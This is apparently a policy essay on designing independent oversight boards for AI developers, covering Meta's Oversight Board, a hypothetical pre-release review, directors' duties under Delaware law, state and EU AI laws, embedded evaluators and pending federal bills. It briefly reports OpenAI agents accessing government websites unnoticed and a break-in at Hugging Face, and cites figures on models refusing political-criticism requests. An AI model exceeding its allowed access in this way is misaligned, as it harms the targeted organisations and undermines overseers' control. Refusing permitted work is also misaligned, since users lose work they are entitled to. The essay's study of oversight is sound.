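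The Oversight Board addressed AI developers on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026) summarises the letter as saying that an oversight body must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees. These requirements are much less demanding than the July proposal, since a purely advisory council could meet all of them.

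Yoshino thinks the board's advice has mattered more than its binding rulings. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast episode from August, he said he had repeatedly asked before joining whether the board's decisions would bind Meta, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for the company. But he said many of the posts the board ruled on broke Meta's rules so plainly that anyone who looked properly would have removed them, while the recommendations dealt with why Meta had missed them.

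The argument for giving a board binding power is stronger for AI models than for social media posts. Meta can reject good advice about its rules and still adopt it a year later, but an AI company that rejects a warning about a dangerous model may not be able to undo the damage.

### Judging a model before its release

Yoshino compares the Oversight Board's work to that of a court. The board asks whether Meta applied its own rules correctly to a post, and then whether those rules are compatible with international human rights law. Members can look at the post, and if they make a mistake, Meta can usually restore or remove the post later.

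A board that reviewed a model before release would have to predict how dangerous it would be. The board would rely mainly on tests of whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The company would normally run most of these tests, and a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, told Yoshino that it would be hard to find any body with enough expertise, time and money for major decisions about AI. Yoshino's reply was mostly about how many boards there should be. He later said that the board's principles of governance would transfer best to AI. That seems right, but members can't use those principles to judge whether a test result is reassuring.

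The Oversight Board's own research suggests it could already produce useful findings about AI and free expression, a subject it knows well. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked AI models to write material criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. But testing an unreleased model for hacking ability would require security specialists, safe facilities and much more help from the developer.

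### A hypothetical 30-day review

An AI company could sign a contract that forbids it to release a major new model without the approval of 11 part-time board members, who would have 30 days to decide.

| Days | Step | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The board's staff check the company's documents | The company omits a bad result |
| 4–17 | Two outside teams test the model | They run out of time or miss a dangerous ability |
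| 18–22 | The teams report, and members question the company's safety staff | Staff are afraid to speak openly |
| 23–26 | Members deliberate and vote | Too few can take part, or they don't understand the evidence |
| 27–30 | The board publishes its decision, and the directors may try to override it | The company releases the model anyway |

The company would have to hand over all its test results, including those from tests it abandoned. The board would also need a description of the safeguards, reports of incidents during development, the company's current safety framework and any written objections from its staff. The 30 days should start only once the board's staff confirm that they have everything on the list. Otherwise, the company could deliver an important result on day 28. The board's staff would still rely on the company's honesty. The Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership*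 acknowledges that the Board depends on information that only Meta can provide.

Part-time members would need outside experts to check the tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of organisations that assess AI systems, sets out suitable terms. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. The letter also calls for several organisations with different expertise that are free to reveal where they disagree.

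With two weeks each, the teams could repeat the most important tests and add a few of their own. If one team called the model safe and the other did not, members without technical training would have to decide which experts to believe. They might trust the team that explained itself better.

Suppose two members of an eleven-member board withdraw because of conflicts of interest and another is ill. The remaining eight meet the quorum of six and vote five to three for release. The company can launch the model if the contract requires a majority of those voting, but not if it requires six votes, a majority of the whole board.

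Requiring six votes is safer, because otherwise four members could approve a dangerous model at a meeting of six. But this rule makes every absence count as a vote against release, so the company could fairly complain if a member's illness blocked its product. Substitute members would solve most of this problem.

The contract must also specify what happens if the board hasn't decided by day 30. The company gains from every delay if silence counts as approval, but the board can block a model without giving a reason if silence counts as refusal. One short extension followed by a compulsory vote is probably the best compromise.

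The company might insist on a right to override the board. Under the rule that Schuett and colleagues suggest, its directors would need a majority at least as large as the board's. If the board voted eight to three (73%) against release, a company with seven directors would need six of them to override it, since five would be only 71%. The rule doesn't work for the five-to-three vote, in which most voters supported release but the model didn't get the required six votes. The directors would have no majority against release to match, so the contract would need a fixed threshold for such cases.

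If the company ignored the decision, the board could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that it had lost any money. The contract could set the payment for a breach in advance, though American courts generally won't enforce one that is far out of proportion to the expected loss. Even a large payment might not deter the company. If the model would earn $20 million a day, a company facing a 60-day delay would come out $1.1 billion ahead by breaking the contract and paying $100 million, assuming it could never recover the lost sales.

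A court order to withdraw the model would be more effective if the board could get one quickly, but no order could recall copies people had already downloaded. A veto written into the company's certificate of incorporation would be harder to ignore than a contract. The March article in Just Security also suggests that companies tell shareholders what an oversight board finds, so investors would at least know about a breach.

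Yoshino and Lemos want the board to publish detailed reasons for its decisions, but a full explanation of what makes a model dangerous could help people misuse it. The board could publish its vote and a summary at once and release the details later, although outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the board was right.

The procedure would not cover a model that the company never planned to release, such as the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. The contract could also require approval before risky internal tests, but 11 part-time members could not spend a month on each test.

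### Which rules the board would apply

Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) criticised the organisations building AI models for also deciding "what counts as passing", whereas a drug company does not have the final say on whether its trial results are good enough. A board could take its standard from human rights law, a company's safety framework or a document such as Claude's constitution.

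Yoshino prefers international human rights law to ethics, which he finds too subjective and too dependent on small groups of like-minded people. Many countries have developed human rights law together over decades. Human rights law would help a board judge a model that discriminates against job applicants, invades people's privacy or refuses to criticise a dictator, but it is much less helpful on catastrophic risk. A right to life gives a board good reason to worry about biological weapons, but it doesn't determine whether a 1% chance that a model will help someone build one is acceptable.

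A safety framework is closer to what a release review needs, because it can link particular test results to particular safeguards. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Yoshino and Lemos would accept a company's own standards if it commits to them in advance. The contract could therefore fix the version that applies to each model before testing begins, and let the company weaken it only with the board's consent.

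Claude's constitution instead describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models, and Nossel calls it a constitution "about vibes, not rights". The 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) expresses regret that the new version does not, and that it fails to clearly integrate protections such as freedom of religion. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

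Even with those changes, the constitution would be a poor test of whether to release a model. A board could use it to check whether Claude behaves as Anthropic intends, but a model can follow most of its instructions and still be too dangerous to sell. Better definitions would help more with everyday disputes about what Claude should do. An article excerpted by The Living Library proposes that AI companies build internal courts for such disputes, whose rulings would gradually clarify the models' rules. The article argues that such a court would suit AI far better than Meta's Oversight Board would. It would probably be faster and better informed, but it would lack the independence that the Oversight Board's members consider essential.

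The most workable standard for reviewing a release is a safety framework that the company can't quickly change, with human rights law limiting what the framework may allow. This would resemble how the Oversight Board reviews Meta's rules. An AI board would still have to decide for itself whether the framework's risk limits were strict enough.

### One board for several companies

A shared board could afford better experts than a board serving a single company. It could also compare models from different developers and hold them to the same standard. Meta once promised its board at least $35 million a year, according to The Star, though other reports put the figure at $30 million. If five AI companies split $35 million equally, each would pay $7 million. A safety board might cost more because of its testing, but the companies would still save money by sharing it.

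A single shared board would also stop companies from looking for the most lenient reviewer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to proposals to let developers choose among competing private organisations to certify their safety. It suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk.

The Oversight Board has already tried and failed to attract other companies. Yoshino said he had hoped his contacts at firms such as Google, LinkedIn and PayPal would help, but company after company turned the board down. Rivals saw the board as controlled by Meta, worried about their confidential information, and did not want Meta to get the credit. Some told him they loved the board's published opinions but had no reason to join because they could read them for free.

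Companies using the board's opinions for free would be less of an obstacle for a safety board than for a social media board. A ruling on hate speech can guide any social network, but approval of one company's model gives a rival little evidence about whether its own model is safe. Confidentiality would be a much bigger obstacle, because the board would see unreleased models from direct competitors. It would need separate review teams and strict limits on what members could share, which would reduce the benefit of pooling expertise.

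Yoshino concluded that a company can't set up its own board and expect its rivals to join later. If the companies don't act together from the start, each will need its own board. He would have preferred an Oversight Board that many companies funded from the beginning, but he would still want more than one body, because a single one would have too much power.

### How AI companies have responded

No frontier AI company seems to have publicly accepted such a binding board, although some have privately shown interest in working with the Oversight Board. Their leaders have been more willing to invite outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter welcomes public calls for embedded evaluators from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. An evaluator can embarrass a company with a bad report, but the company still decides whether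 to release the model.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the creation of Meta's board, said on the podcast that people at TikTok, YouTube and other companies had considered similar boards but decided against them because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis of their own. Klonick also found that some senior people at Meta who had opposed the board came to like it, partly because it did difficult thinking for the company's policy staff. Other companies may not discover this benefit unless something pushes them to set up a board.

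The events of autumn 2026 are some evidence that a crisis will not be enough to bring about binding oversight. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies without the company noticing. On 29 September, the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It left audits to the companies' own boards of directors and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected that the companies remained free to define their own oversight. The Oversight Board published its open letter two days after the signing.

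Supporters of stronger oversight have not united behind a binding board either. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four other open letters and found that relatively few people had signed more than one. All four letters called for independent oversight but had different priorities. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. DeepMind's unionising staff asked their own employer for an oversight body but have not said whether its decisions should bind Google.

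### Who would oversee the board

A board that could block a product worth billions of dollars would have a lot of power, and nobody would have elected it. Under the July proposal, members would control who joined them, and the company could not punish them for their decisions. These rules would also protect a board that had become careless or unreasonably hostile to the company.

Yoshino and Lemos rely mainly on openness to prevent this, since anyone can criticise a published decision. The March article would add other watchdogs, including civil society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. But these critics could check little more than the procedure if the board had to keep its most important technical evidence secret.

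A separate team with access to that evidence could review the board's decisions a year later, comparing members' predictions about each approved model with what happened after its release. This would show whether the board was regularly too lenient, but not whether it was too strict, because nobody can observe the harm a blocked model would have caused.

Somebody would also have to appoint that team, most obviously a government agency. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a plan, reportedly under White House review, for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private body regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar arrangement would make an AI board answerable to the public but could also expose it to political pressure. *Trump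 just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

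## Whether a board can take over responsibility for safety from companies and governments

Being responsible for safety can mean doing the work that keeps a product safe or answering for the harm when that work fails, and different people can do each. A landlord can hire an engineer to inspect a lift, but if it falls, the injured tenants can still sue the landlord. An ethics board can take on part of an AI company's safety work, such as reviewing test results or deciding whether a model is ready for release. But it can hardly answer for harm the model causes, because it has little money and the law puts most duties on companies and their directors.

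### What directors can hand over

Directors of a Delaware company can delegate nearly all of the safety work and rely in good faith on experts, but they can't delegate their duty of oversight. Two court cases largely define that duty.

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. In 1994 the US government charged it with paying doctors to refer patients, and the affair eventually cost it about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement (*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 1996) that changed the company's procedures but did not make any director pay. The court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information about its legal compliance and performance. They do not have to know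 everything their employees do. If they were unaware of the wrongdoing, they would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

Caremark's directors passed this test easily, with an ethics committee, an outside auditor's report and a telephone hotline for employees. The court said the shareholders' theory was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win a judgment on.

Directors' legal duty to monitor their company became somewhat easier to enforce after a food poisoning case. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes only ice cream, killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report problems to them. Warnings had reached the managers but not the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead in *Marchand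 II v. Barnhill* (2019) because these facts suggested that the directors had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk.

Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food regulations, but the court did not accept this as proof that the directors had a system of their own (Frawley, Frumkin and Veeraraghavan, *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, 2019). According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), the court also said that a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may have failed in its duty.

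The court treated such a failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness. The difference matters to directors because Delaware lets a company shield them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Directors of an AI company could therefore make an ethics board part of their reporting system, but reports couldn't stop there. If every report of a dangerous incident went to the ethics board and none reached the directors, the directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. They would be safer if the ethics board had to tell them what it found. They could then rely on its judgment in subjects its members understood, unless they knew that managers were keeping information from it.

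The warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also seem to have stayed at the lower levels of the company. That alone would not make its directors liable, because OpenAI had a safety committee and a shareholder would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that a system failed.

*Marchand* also fits some AI companies better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so the safety of their models is about as central to them as food safety was to Blue Bell, while Google has many other businesses. Food safety was already covered by law, whereas many of the risks from AI were not until recently. This matters because Delaware judges have been far more willing to blame directors for ignoring the law than for misjudging a business risk.

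Even a successful suit of this kind would not help the victims much, because the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

Delaware's courts and legislature have also addressed whether directors can sign away their freedom to decide. The investment bank Moelis had promised its founder a veto over its board's decisions. A judge struck down this agreement in 2024, and the legislature quickly passed a law allowing such contracts (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It*, 2025). The new text, quoted in a 2024 opinion of the Delaware Courts, lets a company promise to obtain the consent of "one or more persons or bodies" before it takes certain actions. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the original ruling. According to Stark (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance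 Case*, the court considered the disputed terms voidable at most, not void, so they stand unless somebody challenges them successfully.

An AI company can therefore probably give an ethics board a real veto by contract. The new law covers contracts with current or future shareholders, so the ethics board might need to own a share, or an investor might have to sign on its behalf. The company would then break the contract if it released a model without the ethics board's consent. Even with that consent, the directors would still have to decide whether the release was wise, and the ethics board's approval would not excuse them if they knew the model was dangerous.

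### The duties of AI developers

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Newer AI laws protect the public more directly and place their duties on the developer.

| Law | Who has the duties | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the Act set August 2026 as the start of fines |
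| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

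None of the three lets a company pass its duties to an ethics board or escape a fine because the board approved a model, but they do leave room for such a board. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that follow it must assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation, and can give oversight to either a committee of directors or a suitable independent body, such as a council. A company that chose a council would still be responsible for complying. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, but it still had to comply with the Act.

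California's law more directly addresses the problem in the Blue Bell case. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. It might be useful for an ethics board to receive the reports too, but officers and directors would still have to read them.

SB 53 probably also strengthens directors' older duty of oversight. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework was breaking a promise, but a large developer that does so now is breaking California law. Directors who never checked would look more like they had ignored the law than misjudged a business risk.

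For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. A company of that size could treat $1 million as a minor cost. An ordinary lawsuit may be the greater threat in California.

### Who gets sued

California brought such a suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

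California sued OpenAI, which has the most powerful safety committee of any AI company. The state could not have sued the committee separately, because a committee isn't a legal person. The committee could matter as evidence, but it is hard to predict which side it would help. OpenAI might point to it as a sign of care, and the state might answer that a company with such a committee plainly knew the danger.

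An outside board with its own legal entity would be easier to sue, but it would have so little money that a lawsuit would hardly be worthwhile. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A board with $35 million, roughly what Meta once promised its Oversight Board for a year, could pay at most 3.5% of $1 billion.

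Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that a company should at first be strictly liable for harm from its AI, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He says a company's failure to understand how its AI worked should be "the exact opposite of a defense". He would also pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reached an entity with enough money, so a company could not avoid liability by moving its riskiest decisions to a thinly funded board.

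His reason is that companies sold tobacco, asbestos and opioids at a profit, and their shareholders often earned back more than they had invested without ever fully compensating society for the harm. This history is a good reason to distrust the usual assumption that shareholders get paid last.

Strict liability might keep useful products off the market, and Strine accepts that a rule based on fault could work better once companies can reliably prove that their AI is safe. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. For harms of that size, holding a company liable afterwards is a poor substitute for doing the safety work beforehand, so it matters more who does that work.

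### The employees' doubt

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

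They also argued that the companies know a lot about the dangers of their models that nobody else knows. In 2024, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped many from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and most of these risks were not illegal.

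The signers asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board of directors, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI said in The Hill's *AI whistleblowers warn of dangers, call for transparency* that it was proud of its safety record and that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI had announced its first safety committee, which included Altman, the week before.

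The letter's claim that bespoke structures are not sufficient is fairly modest, since they can still be useful. Altman later left OpenAI's committee, and the committee formally delayed two models, so such structures evidently can have some effect. But the committee, the best corporate safeguard in the industry, owes its firmest guarantees to the attorneys general of two states, who had leverage because they could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. This supports the employees' claim more than it refutes it.

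### Testing the case against a substitute

There are several more specific arguments that an ethics board cannot replace companies' and governments' own efforts. Some of them would also apply to directors and regulators.

The simplest obstacle to a board taking over responsibility for safety is lack of time. Eleven members who each give ten days a year work 110 days in total, about half of what one full-time employee works. The roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI work about 44,000 days a year. Board members would have to spend most of their days reading summaries by people who know far more than they do.

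Company directors are part-timers too, and the independent directors of large American companies are 63 years old on average. Strine thinks they are tempted to see themselves as "bit players" in a production scripted by the chief executive, and that successful people dislike admitting what they don't understand. His example is the energy company Enron, which claimed to have protected itself against a fall in its own share price through special entities. Enron had funded those entities with its own shares, so the protection would fail if the price fell. Most of the directors were respectable people who apparently didn't know this. A director could have exposed the problem by asking how the scheme would work in a crisis.

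Ethics boards and boards of directors both lack time and knowledge, but directors have more authority. They can order employees to investigate, hire their own experts and dismiss a chief executive who hides things. Strine recommends that they form a committee of the directors who know the most about their industry to oversee its main risks, instead of leaving everything to an audit committee of finance experts. An ethics board could make up for some of its weakness by reporting to such a committee, which could demand documents that managers had refused to give to outsiders.

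Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well even a powerful committee uses its time. Just Security notes that OpenAI's committee did not stop the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The committee doesn't publish its decisions, so it's unclear whether it approved these features after examining them or never considered them.

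Contracts and promises can also lapse. Meta can stop paying for its board after 2028, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Governments change course too. Strine, who finished his article in 2024, took some hope from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. But an executive order is the easiest kind of government rule to cancel. A legislature has to vote in public to repeal a statute, and the companies under it can't let it expire. A statute is therefore considerably harder to remove than a contract that a company may decline to renew, but a veto in a company's certificate of incorporation could be nearly as hard to remove as a statute.

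The argument about competitors is stronger. An ethics board usually binds one company and can't control its competitors. If five companies have equally risky models and a board stops one of them, the total risk falls by at most a fifth, and by less if customers move to the other four. The risk might rise if the company that stopped was the most careful, which is roughly why Anthropic gave up its promise. Strine compares an unregulated market to a football match with a bad referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

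A board shared by several companies would reduce this problem if they all joined. A law also binds companies that would not join voluntarily, so a government can deal with competition much better than a board can, but its reach is still limited. Strine points out that dangerous AI will be dangerous everywhere, wherever its developer is legally based. He worries that small countries will attract AI companies by offering to protect them from liability, much as tax havens attract companies' profits. California can regulate most of the leading American developers because they operate there, and the EU can regulate companies that want European customers. Neither can do much about a developer that stays out of both places.

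Ethics boards are also unelected, which matters most when a decision involves a choice between values and not just a technical judgment. A board that delays a model by six months also delays any good it would have done for patients or scientists, and the people affected can't vote the members out. In Strine's view, "humans must set the rules, not corporations", and a board created by a corporation doesn't obviously meet that standard.

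The objection is much weaker if legislators set the acceptable level of risk and the board only decides whether a model meets it. Courts and safety inspectors routinely do this kind of work without being popular with everyone. People might also prefer a body that the government doesn't control for some subjects. Just Security gives the example of Gabon, which suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. An elected government is a party to any dispute over whether an AI model may criticise a president. But it is hard to see why a private board should have the last word on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

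The last argument is that others may become less careful because the board exists. Suppose a company's safety team misses 10 out of every 100 dangerous flaws, and an ethics board catches half of those, so 5 get through. If the team becomes less careful because the board will check its work, and now misses 20, then 10 get through, as many as before the board existed. If the team misses 30, then 15 get through, and the company is worse off than it was without the board.

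| Flaws the team misses, out of 100 | Flaws left if the board catches half | Compared with a careful team and no board |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 fewer |
| 20 | 10 | The same |
| 30 | 15 | 5 more |

The assumption that the board catches half is generous. If it sees only what the safety team has found, it may catch none of the flaws the team missed, in which case any relaxation does harm.

No one seems to have measured whether safety teams at AI companies behave like this, and people who expect a hostile reader might well take more care. Critics worry more about the effect on governments. A minister who would rather not regulate can point to a company's impressive board as a reason to wait. Companies may encourage this. Strine writes that technology firms have publicly committed to ethics while quietly undermining effective regulation. An ethics board could guard against being used this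 way if its charter let it comment on the company's lobbying, but none of the boards described here is known to have had that task.

### Slow laws and weak agencies

These arguments compare an imperfect board with a government that does its job, and the second isn't always available.

A company can set up an ethics board in a few weeks, but legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine providers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues that regulating AI "from the outside" seems unhelpful at best, because so many of its uses and abilities are still unknown. She cites the employees' letter, whose signers say effective government oversight is missing, but she argues that companies lack an internal mechanism to correct the balance of power.

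She is right that outsiders learn about new abilities late, but outside rules can still be useful. SB 53 requires large developers to write down how they will deal with the dangers they find, and then holds them to it. This works reasonably well for risks that legislators haven't thought of, though less well if a company writes an undemanding framework.

The state of federal oversight in the United States is the best argument for keeping other safeguards. The government gets access to new models before release under a voluntary framework, which an executive order called for in June 2026. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)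 describes the result as licensing in practice. No ethics board is known to have taken a model off the market. The government was able to do so immediately, but it had not published standards that would have let a developer know what to expect.

The agency that should supply the expertise is in poor shape. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November the agency still had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute.

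ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Meta's board has had more money than that. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence its findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money.

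The story contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. For AI, September's White House pact relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will check that companies police themselves.

A weak agency is a reason to have an ethics board, but it also limits what the board can be expected to achieve. The boards that have worked best relied on a public authority in some way. OpenAI's committee is backed by two attorneys general, and the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health business worked alongside a data protection regulator that could demand changes. Axon's board had no such backing when the company went against its vote. Independent layers of oversight do add up, as Schuett and colleagues argue, but an ethics board works better as a second layer, behind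 a public authority.

The defeat of OpenAI's directors in 2023 also suggests that a board can't take over responsibility for safety, since their legal power did not protect them from pressure by employees and investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) notes that Altman later returned to the board as well. A regulator that orders a company to withdraw a model doesn't depend on the loyalty of the company's staff and can't be replaced by its investors.

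### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers have tried another way to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI made its own arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

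These arrangements address the objection about time and information better than any ethics board has. Someone with an employee's access can look for test results that weren't in the board's briefing and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. Evaluators are also specialists, while an ethics board may consist mostly of lawyers and academics.

Evaluators can only report what they find. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such power.

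Ethics boards and evaluators therefore complement each other. Evaluators can give a board the evidence it needs to use its veto well, and the board can block decisions that evaluators have no power to stop. A company could let its ethics board read the evaluators' full reports before redaction and set some of the questions they investigate. This would take little effort, and managers would no longer be the board's only source. Both groups would still depend on the company, which invited them and could presumably send the evaluators away when their agreement ends.

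### The regulator in the pending bills

Only a government can make such access compulsory. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

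The proposals differ in strictness. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

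| | Ethics board | Embedded evaluators | Regulator in the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Advises, and sometimes decides | Test and report | Evaluates models and blocks dangerous ones |
| Access to the company | What the company agrees to share | Close, but on the company's terms | A legal right |
| Can it stop a release? | Only if the company has given it that power | No | Yes |
| Does it cover rivals? | Rarely | Only those that invite them | Yes |
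| Who could weaken it? | The company, and sometimes its shareholders | The company | Congress, the White House and the courts |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both kinds of responsibility, since government evaluators would check the safety work and the developer would pay for harm. It would also make the comparison to bank examiners roughly accurate. The MONITOR Act has the same difficulty as a private board's veto, since someone must decide how safe is safe enough, but it gives that decision to officials whom voters can at least influence.

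All three would place the regulator in the same department as the centre that lost two directors within a few months and stopped publishing. A legal power to block models would be much less useful if the regulator had $10 million a year and took informal instructions from the White House. Congress could protect the regulator by giving its head a fixed term, securing its budget and requiring it to publish its findings. A good charter gives an ethics board much the same protections.

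Some decisions would stay with the companies whatever Congress did. A regulator that looks for catastrophic risks would probably not address whether ChatGPT should write erotica, or whether Google should sell AI to a particular army. Most of these choices are legal, and people disagree about them for moral reasons, so outside advice is useful and a government veto would often be unwelcome.

The bills would not help soon in any case. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Until then, American developers will answer mainly to state laws, European rules and the courts, and much of the outside scrutiny of their unreleased models will come from people they have chosen to give access.
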